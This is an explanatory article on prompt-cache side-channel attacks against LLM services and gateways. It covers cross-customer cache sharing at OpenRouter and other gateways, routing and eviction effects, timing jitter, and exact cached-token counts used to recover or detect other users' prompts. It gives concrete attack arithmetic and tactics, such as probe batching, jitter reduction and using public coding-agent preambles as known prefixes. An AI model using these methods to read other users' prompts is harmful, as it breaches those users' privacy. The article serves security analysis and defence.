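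To see how common the problem was, the researchers selected every proprietary chat model that appeared in OpenRouter's daily top 50 by token volume between 26 July and 1 August 2026. They fixed this list of 28 model labels before anyone knew the cache results. For 12 labels, Bob could read Alice's cache entries on at least one route. One label was clearly negative on the route tested, 11 were inconclusive and four were not tested. Of the 13 labels with a clear result, 12 were positive.

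The 12 labels accounted for 33.7 percent of the eligible models' token volume and 7.1 percent of OpenRouter's total. These percentages measure how popular the affected models are, and are a poor guide to how many requests an attacker could probe. OpenRouter may serve one label through several providers and credentials, and a label counted as positive if just one pair of accounts shared a cache on one route. Some of that traffic also uses customers' own keys. The 11 inconclusive labels are not evidence of safety, because their tests failed a control, for instance when Alice could not get a cache hit on her own prompt.

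Smaller gateways gave mixed results. Sun and colleagues found four live services that ran NewAPI or Sub2API and let them open two accounts. Three leaked between customers on at least one route. The two Sub2API services leaked intermittently, with hits in two of nine and one of eight valid trials. This roughly fits a gateway that only sometimes picks the same credential for both customers. Two more services, whose software the researchers could not identify, leaked in both directions.

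#### One provider that shared across teams

The researchers also tested two more providers directly. Provider B kept the caches of different workspaces separate. At Provider C, two teams appeared to share a cache, because the cached-token count rose by 832 above a background of 128 when both used the same conversation identifier. Sun and colleagues call this an association because they did not repeat the test with different identifiers. They do not name the provider, so its customers cannot tell whether they are affected. The severity of any sharing also depends on what Provider C means by a "team". Gu and colleagues noted that some providers use the word for what others call an organisation, in which case two teams could be two unrelated companies.

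### More customers than separate accounts

Large gateways can't easily give every customer a separate cache domain at the provider, because providers don't offer enough of them. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and a customer who wants a second organisation has to ask OpenAI to create it. Anthropic separates them by workspace and allows 100 workspaces per organisation, all sharing the organisation's overall rate limit. On Bedrock and Google's managed service, each organisation has one cache domain for Claude.

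If a gateway has more customers than domains it can obtain, at least two customers must share one. Spreading customers evenly keeps the largest group as small as possible, but with 1,000 customers and 100 workspaces, each customer would still share with nine others. OpenRouter reports more than 10 million users. If they were spread evenly over the 100 workspaces of a single Anthropic organisation, there would be more than 100,000 in each.

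Splitting customers across workspaces still helps against an attacker targeting one particular victim. If the gateway assigns each customer permanently to one of 100 workspaces, a new account has about a one percent chance of sharing the victim's workspace, and the attacker would need many accounts to improve those odds. Splitting helps much less against an attacker who will accept any victim, since every workspace has many customers. The protection also weakens if the gateway picks a new credential for each request, as three of the five tested gateways do by default, because the attacker's requests are then spread across workspaces.

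The argument applies only to boundaries that the provider guarantees. A gateway can instead keep all its customers in one organisation and attach a different label for each, which worked in the trials at Provider A. But when Sun and colleagues wrote, no provider they had measured offered such a label as a security boundary.

Some gateways have even fewer ways to separate their customers' caches. Sub2API can resell the quota of consumer subscriptions, which offer no workspaces or projects, so everyone whose requests go through one subscription shares whatever cache it has. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) links to an investigation of a market, apparently mostly in China, in which resellers pool keys from free trials and sometimes from stolen credit cards. Most of them use One API or its successor NewAPI, both legitimate products. A reseller working with stolen credentials is unlikely to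 put much effort into separating its customers' caches.

### Have the providers fixed the problem?

Fahey writes that most providers have adopted separate caches per account or organisation since the 2024 audit. The evidence supports him for direct customers of the largest companies. OpenAI and Anthropic document this separation, Gu and colleagues confirmed it for one chat model at each, and Fahey found it in place at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. Someone with an ordinary account at one of these providers should not be able to probe another organisation's prompts.

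There is less evidence about the other services that shared caches in 2024. Neither Fahey nor Sun and colleagues list Deep Infra, Lepton, Perplexity, Replicate or Azure's embedding service among the services they retested directly. Some may be among the "at least five" that made changes, but that count includes changes to documentation. Given Provider C, we shouldn't assume every provider has caught up.

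The providers' fix separates accounts, but a gateway puts many customers behind one account, so the fix does not solve the problem for them. Fahey describes this as a gap in responsibility. The provider sees one organisation reusing its own prompts, while the gateway may not know how the provider's cache works.

OpenRouter has known about the problem since at least late 2025. Fahey first wrote to the company on 14 November and sent a draft of his paper on 12 December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see his code, but he received no reply after inviting its staff to the repository. More than eight months after his first message, Sun and colleagues still found customers reading one another's entries. OpenRouter's caching guide describes "sticky" routing, which keeps related requests with the same provider so that they hit the cache more often. This does not separate customers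 whose requests OpenRouter sends to that provider under its own credentials.

In August 2026, according to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation described the `prompt_cache_key` field as a way to influence routing and hit rates. By late November, it described the field as a way to separate cache reuse between groups of requests, and so to help prevent probing. A gateway can therefore use a documented method to separate customers within one organisation, without having to obtain thousands of organisations. However, OpenAI doesn't guarantee that this will prevent probing, and the gateway has to send a different key for each customer. When Sun and colleagues had customers set distinct keys themselves, four of the five gateways they tested passed the keys on, but LiteLLM's chat interface dropped the field and its customers continued to share a cache.

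Gateways carry a small part of the world's LLM traffic. Sun and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenRouter, the largest gateway in their study, handled about two percent of all tokens in May 2026. But any application that sends its users' prompts to a provider under one key has the same arrangement, and nobody has measured how many of these applications give each user a separate cache.

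## Can an attacker reach the right machine before the entry is gone?

An attacker who shares a cache domain with a victim must still get a probe to a machine that holds the victim's entry before that machine discards it. The laboratory attacks avoided this problem because each ran on a single server. A large commercial service may run dozens of replicas and keep an unused entry for only a few minutes, so it is reasonable to doubt that an attacker could read a prompt there. How much protection this gives depends on how the service routes requests, how long entries last, and whether the target prompt is sent repeatedly.

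### Forty replicas and random routing

Suppose a service runs 40 replicas of a model, each with its own cache, and sends every request to one of them at random. As Modular's *inference routing* points out, a follow-up request has about a 1/N chance of reaching the same machine out of N. One probe in 40 therefore reaches the replica with the victim's entry. Early Bird used an average of 111.46 queries per recovered token on one server. To get that many queries to the right replica, the attacker needs about

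$$40 \times 111.46 \approx 4{,}460\ \text{requests per token}.$$

At ten requests a second, an attacker needs 446 seconds to recover the first token. If the server drops the cache entry after five minutes, the attacker runs out of time.

Even this estimate is generous to the attacker, because it assumes he knows which probes reached the right replica. A correct guess that goes to the wrong replica looks the same as a wrong guess. To be 95 percent sure that at least one probe has reached a particular one of 40 replicas, he has to send 119 probes. The first probe of a membership test has a 2.5 percent chance of reaching that replica.

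A gateway can reduce the attacker's chance further by picking a provider credential at random for each request, as Sun and colleagues found NewAPI does by default. If the gateway has five credentials with separate cache domains, the chance falls from one in 40 to one in 200.

### Routing that follows the cache

Random routing is also bad for ordinary customers. The second message in a conversation would reach a replica that has cached the earlier messages only about one time in 40. Many services therefore try to send each request to a replica that has already cached the beginning of that request, which can also help an attacker.

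One method is session affinity, which keeps all requests from one user or conversation on the same replica. vLLM's router can do this by hashing a session or user identifier. With random routing, one in 40 of each attacker's requests reaches the victim's replica. With affinity, about one attacker in 40 shares that replica and can send every probe there, while the rest never reach it. If the service lets an attacker open new sessions freely, they can keep doing so until one is assigned to the victim's replica.

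Routing by prefix helps the attacker much more. The vLLM tutorials *Prefix Aware Routing* and *KV Cache Aware Routing* both show a router sending a request to the same replica as an earlier request that began the same way. An attacker's probes begin with the victim's text, so the router sends them to the replica that holds the victim's entry. The number of replicas then no longer affects how long the attack takes. At ten requests a second, the 111.46 queries needed per token take about 11 seconds, so the attacker can recover about 27 tokens in five minutes.

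OpenAI chooses a machine using a hash of the prompt's first tokens, along with current load and any `prompt_cache_key` that the developer supplies. But if a machine receives more than about 15 requests a minute, OpenAI may send the excess elsewhere. An attacker sending ten requests a second (600 a minute) exceeds that rate by a factor of 40. If only 15 a minute reach the victim's machine, the attacker needs more than seven minutes per token, the same as with random routing over 40 replicas. OpenAI may also spread an application's requests over dozens of machines if its users send 600 a minute with the same opening instructions. All of those machines would then hold the instructions, but one user's question may be on only one of them.

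On models before GPT-5.6, the prompt cache key influences routing, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim's key may well reach a different machine. On newer models, developers don't need the key for routing, and OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* says that after the key changes, the usage data can report a miss even though no physical miss occurred. An attacker using a different key may therefore be able to detect a hit by timing the response even when the cached-token count doesn't show it.

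Hit rates on live services vary widely. All of Fahey's probes for another customer's prompt hit when he reached Groq through OpenRouter, but only 12 of 250 did on the OpenAI route. In two runs on a live gateway route, Sun and colleagues sent 112 probes that began with cached text, and only two missed. They could not tell whether those two had reached the wrong machine or the entry had expired. They had chosen the route after preliminary tests, so their 98 percent hit rate is probably higher than an attacker would usually get. In the OpenAI forum thread *How is prompt_cache_key actually used in API calls?*, a customer reports frequent misses even when the prompt and key stay the same, and recommends sending about 50 requests to prime the cache, with hits becoming frequent about halfway through.

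Some operators avoid the routing problem by letting replicas share a store of cached vectors. If all 40 replicas read from the same store, a probe can find the victim's entry from any of them. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on vLLM combined with LMCache, which loads cached pieces of text from a shared memory pool. In the laboratory, the attack needed as few as 63 requests per token.

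### How long an entry lasts

Engines such as vLLM and SGLang keep entries until they run short of memory, then remove the least recently used ones. If a cache holds $C$ tokens and new requests add $r$ tokens per second, an unused entry lasts roughly

$$T \approx \frac{C}{r}.$$

A cache with room for 250,000 tokens, as in InputSnatch, keeps an entry for 100 seconds if the server stores 2,500 new tokens a second, and for about 42 minutes if it stores 100 a second. More users fill the cache faster, which is why PROMPTPEEK recovered much less once the server had more than about 200 users.

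The attacker's own probes also use up cache memory. Wu and colleagues found that PROMPTPEEK recovered the most text when it sent candidates in batches of 40. Smaller batches slowed the attack, so more of other users' requests piled up in the meantime, and larger batches filled the cache with unnecessary guesses.

The attacker can't see when the server evicts the target, but he can infer it from one of his own old guesses. Suppose he tried "Imagine you were" before finding that the right words were "Imagine you are". He sent this wrong guess after the victim sent her prompt, so the server should evict her prompt first. Once "were" is gone from the cache, he assumes the target is gone too and starts on another prompt.

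Commercial providers also set time limits:

| Service and setting | Documented lifetime |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, default | 5 minutes from last use |
| Anthropic, paid option | 1 hour |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later, default | At least 30 minutes from last use |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later, paid option | At least 12 hours |
| OpenAI, older models, in-memory setting | Usually 5 to 10 minutes without use, at most 1 hour |
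| OpenAI, older models, extended setting | Usually about 30 minutes, at most 24 hours |

Anthropic counts a cache entry's five-minute lifetime from the start of the request, so if an answer takes four minutes to arrive, the customer has only about one minute to send a follow-up before the entry expires. On older OpenAI models that support both cache-retention settings, extended retention is the default unless the organisation has a zero-data-retention agreement with OpenAI.

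Song and colleagues put natural expiry at about five minutes for both companies. OpenAI's default is now 30 minutes, which weakens the objection from scale. In that time, the attacker in the 40-replica example could recover about four tokens with random routing, or 161 if every probe reached the right replica. In 12 hours, he could recover about 97 with random routing. Both random-routing figures assume that he knows which probes reached the right replica.

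An attacker who reads the cached-token count may have even longer, because OpenAI's minimum lifetime applies to the discount, not the stored vectors. If OpenAI gives the discount after the vectors are gone, or when a request reaches a machine that never had them, the attacker could still learn from the count that someone had sent the text.

On most of these settings, using an entry also renews it. A chatbot's system prompt, or the long instructions that a coding agent sends with every request, will stay in the cache as long as somebody uses them every few minutes. Nobody else is likely to send the private question that follows those instructions, so it expires after its author stops sending it, while the instructions remain cached.

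The attacker's probes also help keep entries in the cache, but mostly the part of the prompt he already knows. Wu and colleagues describe a case in SGLang where the cache holds "Imagine you are an IT expert" and memory runs out while the server is processing "Imagine you are an IT specialist". The server keeps the shared words and discards "expert". Similarly, if an attacker has recovered everything up to "IT", his probes keep those words in use but don't stop the next one from being discarded.

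### How probing spoils its own evidence

Because each probe leaves its own text in the cache, an attacker who repeats a guess may hit only his own entry. Sun and colleagues express the problem mathematically. Let $R(q, V)$ be the number of tokens of probe $q$ that match the victim's entries, and $R(q, A)$ the number that match the attacker's own. The server uses the longest match available, so the attacker observes

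$$R(q, V \cup A) = \max\{R(q, V),\, R(q, A)\}.$$

After the attacker sends $q$, his own cache entry matches at least as much of $q$ as the victim's does, so repeating the probe gives the same result whether or not the victim ever sent the text.

An earlier version of Sun and colleagues' extraction program reported three successes on single tokens. They stopped counting these after checking the records and finding that the program's own cache entries could have explained all three. Their current method compares each probe with a control whose text the victim never sent.

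Contamination also undermines attempts to overcome random routing by sending the same probe many times. After eight probes to 40 replicas, there is a 53 percent chance that at least two have reached the same replica, where the second would hit the entry left by the first. The attacker would need 119 probes to be reasonably sure of reaching the victim's replica, but long before then they could no longer tell whether a hit came from the victim's entry or one of their own.

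Routing and eviction hinder timing attacks most because these attacks need repeated measurements. In Early Bird, the attacker got clean measurements only by emptying the cache, which also removed the victim's text.

Emptying the cache would be much harder on a commercial service. OpenAI gives customers no way to clear it, so an attacker would have to send enough traffic to push out other customers' entries on every machine they targeted. For ethical reasons, Song and colleagues did not try this on live services, since it could have disrupted other users.

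Contamination is less of a problem if a service stores entries only at certain points. Anthropic stores an entry only where a request marks a breakpoint, but it also checks earlier positions for existing entries. A probe with its breakpoint after the text being tested could therefore find the victim's entry without storing another at the same position. This would help with a membership test but not token-by-token recovery, because a match can end only where the victim's own request stored an entry.

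### Why system prompts are easier targets than private questions

Most of these obstacles are easier to overcome if the attacker can get the target prompt sent again, as the attacker in Early Bird did with a chatbot's system prompt. If the entry expires or the server evicts it, he can restore it by sending the chatbot another message.

The attacker can also overcome random routing by messaging the chatbot until every replica has cached its system prompt. Each message caches the prompt on the replica that handles it, so reaching all 40 replicas takes about 171 messages on average, or 17 seconds at ten messages a second. A popular chatbot's ordinary users may already send enough messages to do this. The attacker's probes can then find the prompt on whichever replica they reach, so random routing no longer multiplies the number of probes he needs by 40.

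Many replicas even give the attacker more clean measurements, because a guess is cached only on the replicas it has reached. The attacker still needs direct access to the underlying model service, as in Early Bird.

An attacker may not need to empty the cache either. If ordinary traffic keeps renewing the system prompt, he can wait five minutes for his own wrong guesses to expire while the prompt stays cached. Collecting ten samples would take about 50 minutes per token if he tested all the likely candidates in each round. At that rate, recovering 81 tokens, the longest recovery in Early Bird, would take just under three days, which is slow but feasible for a system prompt that stays unchanged for months.

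If a stranger sends a question only once, the attacker can test guesses only while that question stays in the cache, and he usually gets one usable measurement per guess on the replica that holds it. To repeat a measurement, he would have to clear the cache or wait for his own entries to expire, and either would remove the question too. He is therefore very unlikely to recover the question by timing, because with one noisy measurement per guess he soon accepts a wrong token.

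Recovery is more plausible if one probe clearly shows whether a guess is right, as an exact cached-token count can. PROMPTPEEK, which also used a clear signal, needed between 18 and 212 guesses per token on average, depending on the prompts and what the attacker knew. At ten probes a second, 212 guesses take about 21 seconds. At that rate, the attacker could recover about 14 tokens in five minutes or 85 in 30 minutes, but only if every probe reached the right cache and the service reported matches to the exact token.

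Testing whether a one-off message was sent is much easier because a single probe may be enough. Song and colleagues built a document-summarising application on DeepSeek's live service and sent all its users' requests through one account. They had a "victim" upload half of a set of 200 documents, then probed each document once. They used the response times to identify the uploaded documents, with 89 percent accuracy.

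Some private messages also stay in the cache much longer than others. Chat applications and agents usually resend the whole conversation with every turn, which renews the entries for earlier messages. If an agent calls the model every minute for an hour, the user's original request can stay in the cache the whole time, even with a five-minute limit.

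## Can a hit be told from a miss over the internet and under load?

Over the internet, an attacker who times responses can usually detect a hit on a long prefix after a few measurements, but mostly can't detect a match that is one token longer. Other users' traffic makes both harder to detect, and how much harder varies widely even on one machine. If the service reports cached-token counts, the attacker can use those instead of timing responses.

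### How much time a hit saves

A hit saves the time the GPU would have spent computing the matched tokens. Song and colleagues estimated this at 0.045 milliseconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100. In general, for a match of $m$ tokens, a model with $P$ parameters and a GPU that performs $C$ operations per second, the gap between a miss and a hit is about

$$D \approx m \times \frac{2P}{C}.$$

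A cache hit on one 16-token block therefore saves about 0.7 milliseconds, and a hit on 1,024 tokens saves 46 milliseconds. A 70-billion-parameter model would in theory save ten times as much, but the saving would be smaller in practice because providers normally spread such a model over several GPUs.

The formula assumes that the GPU runs at its full rated speed and nothing else takes time. Real measurements come reasonably close to it. Addagada took his times from the server's counters, which exclude network delay, and checked that the supposed misses were misses. *PrefixBench-H100* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) timed the same requests with caching on and off on an H100, the generation of Nvidia GPU after the A100. Sun and colleagues, studying document-retrieval systems, measured a 300-token match on a 7-billion-parameter model. The last column below divides each gap by the length of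 the match.

| Hardware and model size | Matched tokens | Miss (ms) | Hit (ms) | Gap (ms) | Gap per token (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 7B (Addagada) | 1,447 | 104.1 | 38.7 | 65.4 | 0.045 |
| A100, 7B (Addagada) | 2,119 | 149.6 | 32.8 | 116.8 | 0.055 |
| A40, 7B (Sun and colleagues) | 300 | not given | not given | 17.7 | 0.059 |
| H100, 7B, vLLM (Shewale and colleagues) | 2,048 | 92.1 | 37.2 | 54.9 | 0.027 |
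| H100, 7B, vLLM (Shewale and colleagues) | 8,192 | 345.1 | 53.0 | 292.1 | 0.036 |
| H100, 7B, TensorRT-LLM (Shewale and colleagues) | 8,192 | 306.1 | 58.2 | 247.9 | 0.030 |
| Apple M4, 3B (Addagada) | 781 | 1,861 | 173 | 1,688 | 2.16 |

The timing gap between a hit and a miss is smaller on faster hardware. The gaps per token on the H100 are roughly half to two-thirds of those on the A100, and Pennas and colleagues also found a smaller gap when they moved a 7-billion-parameter model from an A100 to an H100. On the Apple M4, a chip for personal computers, the gap per token was about 40 times that on the A100, even though the M4 ran a model less than half the size. A small firm whose staff share a modest machine may therefore leak a much clearer signal than a large provider.

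### What jitter costs the attacker

The time a request spends on the network varies from one request to the next. This variation is called jitter. Suppose it has a standard deviation of $s$, and the attacker averages $n$ response times for his guess and $n$ for a control that is sure to miss. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. If he wants the gap to be at least three standard errors wide, he needs

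$$n = 2\left(\frac{3s}{D}\right)^2$$

samples of each. The table applies this to three illustrative levels of jitter, using the A100 estimate for $D$.

| Extra text matched | Gap | $s$ = 1 ms | $s$ = 5 ms | $s$ = 20 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token, 7B model | 0.045 ms | 8,900 | 222,000 | 3.6 million |
| 1 token, 70B model | 0.45 ms | 89 | 2,200 | 36,000 |
| 16 tokens, 7B model | 0.72 ms | 35 | 870 | 13,900 |
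| 16 tokens, 70B model | 7.2 ms | 1 | 9 | 139 |
| 1,024 tokens, 7B model | 46 ms | 1 | 1 | 4 |

One timing sample each of a hit and a miss is enough to tell them apart once the gap exceeds about 4.2 times the jitter. With 5 milliseconds of jitter, that means a gap of 21 milliseconds, or about 470 cached tokens on the 7-billion-parameter model. OpenAI and Anthropic cache nothing shorter than 512 tokens on recent models. This minimum rules out short matches, but the longer matches that remain are the easiest for an attacker to detect.

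This arithmetic fits the 2024 audit by Gu and colleagues, who could detect long cached prompts over the internet but not the effect of one additional token. Some routes, though, are noisier than the table allows for. Fahey did not get a significant timing result even with 250 long probes to Groq through OpenRouter.

Three standard errors is also a lenient threshold for recovering a prompt. If the attacker sets his cutoff halfway between the two averages, he will mistake about 7 percent of wrong guesses for hits, and he makes many wrong guesses. To match the accuracy of Early Bird's ten-sample classifier, he needs a gap of about 5.1 standard errors. For one token of a 70-billion-parameter model with 5 milliseconds of jitter, that takes about 6,300 samples each of hits and misses. If he had to spend five seconds clearing the cache for each sample of the guess, one guess would take almost nine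 hours.

Song and colleagues assumed a stable connection and left remote noise to future work. They cited NetCAT and NetSpectre, two earlier attacks that read information from a computer's processor across a network, as examples of how to reduce it. An attacker could rent a server close to the provider's data centre, send each guess and its control at the same moment so that both meet similar conditions, or compare the fastest responses instead of the averages, since network delays only add time. Cutting jitter from 5 milliseconds to 1 reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 25. The attacker could then tell a hit from a miss for a single token on a very large model with 89 samples of each kind, if he could collect them without his own earlier probes causing the hits.

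#### When one token saves a lot of work

The timing gap between a hit and a miss depends on how much computation a correct guess saves, and a short guess can save a lot. Addagada points out that a prompt's layout determines how much of it can match. Suppose a customer's name is the fifth token of a 2,119-token prompt and the attacker knows everything after it. If the attacker guesses the name correctly, the rest of the prompt matches too, which saves about 117 milliseconds on Addagada's A100. If the name is at token 1,990, a correct guess saves at most about 7 milliseconds. Developers usually put fixed text first to increase reuse, which also shrinks the timing gap for whatever follows.

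The attack by Sun and colleagues exploits a different kind of cache, which reuses pieces of retrieved documents even when the text before them differs. The attacker guesses the token just before a shared document. If the guess is right, the engine recomputes less of the document to fit it to the new context. In the laboratory, the median difference was 104 milliseconds per token, large enough to detect from one sample with jitter of up to about 25 milliseconds. The calculation showing that ordinary prefix caches resist token-by-token recovery therefore doesn't apply to these systems.

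### Larger models are easier to read

Yan and Zhang reproduced Early Bird's single-token attack on three models, using it to pick the first token of a hidden name from 467 candidates. The attack picked correctly 92.4 percent of the time on a 14-billion-parameter model, 33.4 percent on an 8-billion one and 6.2 percent on a 1.8-billion one. A version of InputSnatch that had to recover both a patient's name and medical condition succeeded in 59.4, 34.2 and 0 percent of cases. Both attacks ran against local A40 servers that processed one request at a time, so these results are close to the best an attacker could get with those models and methods.

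Model size did not have this effect on OptiLeak, which uses the order in which answers arrive. Like PROMPTPEEK, it exploits a scheduler that favours requests with long cache matches, however little time those matches save. It recovered 68.8, 81.8 and 67.6 percent of sensitive tokens on the same three models.

Repeating the measurement makes hits easier to tell from misses, even on the smallest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters. Yan and Zhang measured this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen hit as more hit-like than a randomly chosen miss. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.807 with ten measurements per candidate to 0.962 with twenty.

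Both the time to first token (TTFT) and the intervals between later tokens leak information. Yan and Zhang also asked for 16 tokens and timed each one. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the intervals alone gave an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.98 for TTFT. A high AUROC does not guarantee recovery, though. Early Bird succeeded only a third of the time on that model, partly because the right token had to stand out from 466 wrong ones.

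Pennas and colleagues found the same pattern over a wider range of model sizes, with one request arriving per second. For a half-billion-parameter model, hits and misses took practically the same time at every prefix length they tried. For a 70-billion-parameter model spread over two H100s, the gap appeared at shorter prefixes than for the smaller models. The best commercial models are probably much larger than any of these, but their providers also run them on much more hardware, so it is hard to say whether the gap for those models is wider or narrower.

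### What other users' traffic does to the signal

Abu Bakar studied how other people's requests affect the timing signal on a live vLLM server. The server ran an 8-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia GB10, the chip in the desktop-sized DGX Spark, and real users kept using it throughout. Abu Bakar added "workers", programs that sent further requests, and compared a probe's response time before and after its prefix was cached. Each probe asked for one output token.

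The main measure was Cohen's $d$, the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the response times:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{miss}} - \bar{x}_{\text{hit}}}{s}.$$

Here $d$ is the ratio $D/s$ from the jitter calculation, so the attacker needs about $2(3/d)^2$ samples each of hits and misses. With no artificial workers, $d$ averaged 0.78, which means about 30 samples. Adding two workers caused most of the drop, lowering $d$ to 0.21 and raising the requirement to about 400 samples. With four workers $d$ was 0.14 and with eight it was 0.08, but the differences among two, four and eight workers were too small to distinguish from chance.

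A larger experiment of 120 runs varied the share of each probe's duration that overlapped with artificial requests. Abu Bakar also calculated how often an attacker would be right if he compared a hit and a miss several times and took a majority vote. If he is right with probability $p$ on one pair, his chance of being right after nine is

$$\sum_{i=5}^{9} \binom{9}{i} p^i (1-p)^{9-i}.$$

The published table gives 0.600 for nine pairs at full overlap, but the formula and the paper's text both give 0.699. The table below uses recalculated values and adds the approximate number of pairs a majority vote would need to be right 99 percent of the time.

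| Overlap with artificial requests | AUROC | Right on one pair | Right on a majority of nine | Pairs needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.650 | 69.5% | 89.5% | 30 |
| 39% | 0.564 | 57.5% | 68% | 240 |
| 61% | 0.531 | 52.5% | 56% | 2,200 |
| Nearly 100% | 0.574 | 58.4% | 70% | 190 |

The signal was weakest at 61 percent overlap and partly recovered on a fully occupied server. Abu Bakar suggests that intermittent traffic is worse for an attacker because the queue may be long for one request of a pair and short for the other, while constant traffic slows both about equally. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Variation in the number of simultaneous background requests had a correlation of −0.42 with $d$, compared with −0.11 for the amount of overlap, so it better predicted a weak signal. When Abu Bakar repeated three of the conditions in alternation to rule out changes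 over the day, the middle one again gave the weakest signal.

Without artificial workers, the average $d$ also varied a great deal on the same machine, from 1.13 in the first experiment to 0.25 in the alternating one. By the formula above, an attacker would have needed 14 samples of each kind in the first experiment and 290 in the alternating one. Abu Bakar thinks that real users' traffic may account for at least part of this difference. If so, anyone who measures such a signal only once, at a quiet hour or a busy one, can misjudge the number of samples an attack needs by a factor of 20.

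Load also sharply reduced $d$ on a model split across two GB10 machines, from 3.418 to 0.511 with four workers. Telling a hit from a miss at 0.511 still requires only about 70 samples, fewer than many of the supposedly quiet runs on one machine required. Two small trials with SGLang were inconclusive. In both, $d$ rose slightly but not significantly under load, and Abu Bakar had no quiet baseline because the SGLang server shared its hardware with the busy vLLM server.

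This is careful work by one author on small machines, and its numbers should not be applied directly to a commercial service. Two workers are a substantial load for a desktop computer but might barely slow a server built for hundreds of simultaneous requests. Abu Bakar also doesn't report how long the probes were, only that the server accepted at most 4,096 tokens. This omission is serious because a 2,000-token probe produces 20 times the timing gap of a 100-token one. The study shows that load can turn a readable signal into a very poor one, but not whether load would hide a hit on a long document.

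### Bursts, steady traffic and quiet hours

Pennas and colleagues found that queueing hides the gap between hit and miss times from an attacker, whereas Song and colleagues expected the gap to grow when a server handles several requests at once. Pennas and colleagues sent prompts with prefixes of up to 500 tokens to a 13-billion-parameter model at increasing rates, until hits and misses were hard to tell apart. At high rates this happened with every model they tested, on both A100s and H100s.

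In a performance study, Shewale and colleagues found that TTFT depends heavily on how requests arrive. When they sent vLLM bursts of up to 32 simultaneous requests with 4,096-token prefixes, the median TTFT rose from 42 milliseconds for single requests to 759, an increase more than twice as large as the time saved by a hit on 8,192 tokens on an idle server. In a separate test with realistic document prompts, 16 requests arrived per second at even intervals. The median was 19 milliseconds, and 95 percent of responses arrived within 22. An attacker could tell hits from misses on such a server almost as well as on an idle one. Real traffic is less regular, so most servers will fall somewhere between these two cases.

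Response times also depend on the serving engine. At the same steady rate, TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's engine, had a median response time of 29 milliseconds, but its slowest 5 percent of responses took 203 milliseconds or more. Nearly all of these requests benefited from the cache. An attacker relying on a single measurement would have mistaken some of the delayed hits for misses.

Abu Bakar rightly warns against treating a busy server as protected, since traffic drops at night and an attacker can choose when to probe. If the target is a system prompt that stays in use for months, the attacker can wait for a quiet period. If it is a stranger's question that leaves the cache after a few minutes, the attacker has to probe under whatever load the server has at the time, so load protects one-off messages more than it protects system prompts.

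This disagreement matters for the defence proposed by Pennas and colleagues, which saves effort by isolating suspicious prefixes only when its measurements suggest that hits and misses are distinguishable. That is reasonable if the attacker can only measure response times and the server estimates the risk correctly. It doesn't protect a service that also reports to customers how many of their tokens came from the cache.

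### No clock needed

Network and queueing delays don't change the cached-token count, so the objection that jitter hides the difference between a hit and a miss applies only to attackers who have to measure response times.

In the H100 measurements, Shewale and colleagues used the cached-token count that TensorRT-LLM includes with each response to calculate how much of the input came from the cache. Going from single requests to bursts of 32 badly distorted the timing, raising the median TTFT from 52 to 319 milliseconds, but lowered the cached share only from 85 to 83 percent. In another test, the share calculated from TensorRT-LLM's responses matched the one from vLLM's internal counters to within 0.01 percentage points.

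Load can still lower the count by forcing the server to discard entries. When Shewale and colleagues limited the cache to 56,320 tokens, far less than their prompts needed, the cached share fell from 68.2 to 3.6 percent on both engines. The count is still accurate in this case, so the attacker can correctly identify a miss but has checked too late to find the discarded entry.

An exact count of cached tokens helps token-by-token recovery most, because the attacker never has to repeat a guess that his first probe has already cached. A single token of a 7-billion-parameter model then takes one request instead of 222,000 samples, and the size of the model no longer matters.

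The cached-token count can't confirm an individual token if the engine matches only whole blocks. On services that report no count, or an unreliable one as Fireworks does through OpenRouter, the attacker again has to rely on timing despite the jitter. Any provider could force this by removing the count from its responses, but it would also have to stop showing the discount on each request, since anyone who knows the prices can calculate the number of cached tokens from the charge.

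## How much of the prompt must the attacker already know?

To read someone else's prompt, an attacker has to know exactly how it begins, often for 1,024 tokens or more, and then list the likely continuations. The attacker can often get the beginning from coding agents and other standard software, which open every prompt with long public instructions. Listing the continuations is much harder when people write in their own words.

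### A known beginning

A prefix match ends at the first difference, so an attacker can't skip the opening of a message. If the message begins "Hi, my results came back and I have", the attacker can't test guesses about the illness until they have those words exactly right, including the comma.

The laboratory attackers could start with little or no known text because the engines they attacked matched single tokens or short blocks. Commercial services set a minimum length for a cache hit, and below it even a correct guess looks like a miss. OpenAI's minimum on recent models is 1,024 tokens, so an attacker who knew nothing would have to guess the first 1,024 tokens all at once. The longest recovery in Early Bird was 81 tokens, so none of its guesses would have produced a hit under OpenAI's minimum or even Anthropic's lowest, which is 512 tokens.

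Minimum lengths give much less protection when the beginning of the prompt is public. A coding agent sends its instructions and tool descriptions before the user's request, and these are the same for many users. Sun and colleagues collected one such preamble from Claude Code, seven from Cursor and nine from OpenCode. They counted how many tokens an outsider could reproduce before reaching anything that varies between users or runs, such as a date or home directory path. The counts ranged from 1,559 to 8,794, with a median of 2,632. Fifteen of the 17 preambles contained no varying text, and the other two had none in the first 98 percent.

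All 17 therefore exceed OpenAI's minimum, but at least half are shorter than the 4,096 tokens that Anthropic requires on some models. The attacker also needs the same version of the preamble as the victim. He may be able to get it by running the agent and recording what it sends, but a victim who has added her own tools could have a different preamble.

### Blocks and rounded counts

Once the attacker reaches the private text, his progress depends on the smallest extra match he can detect, which in vLLM is a block of 16 tokens by default.

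Matching 16-token blocks instead of single tokens makes little difference if the attacker already knows most of the block. Suppose a form has one field with 50 possible values, and fixed text fills the rest of the block. The attacker needs at most 50 guesses with either method. InputSnatch attacked a form of this kind. But if the block is free text with ten plausible choices for each token, there are 10¹⁶ combinations, and trying them all at ten requests a second would take about 30 million years. One-token matching would reduce the search to at most 160 guesses.

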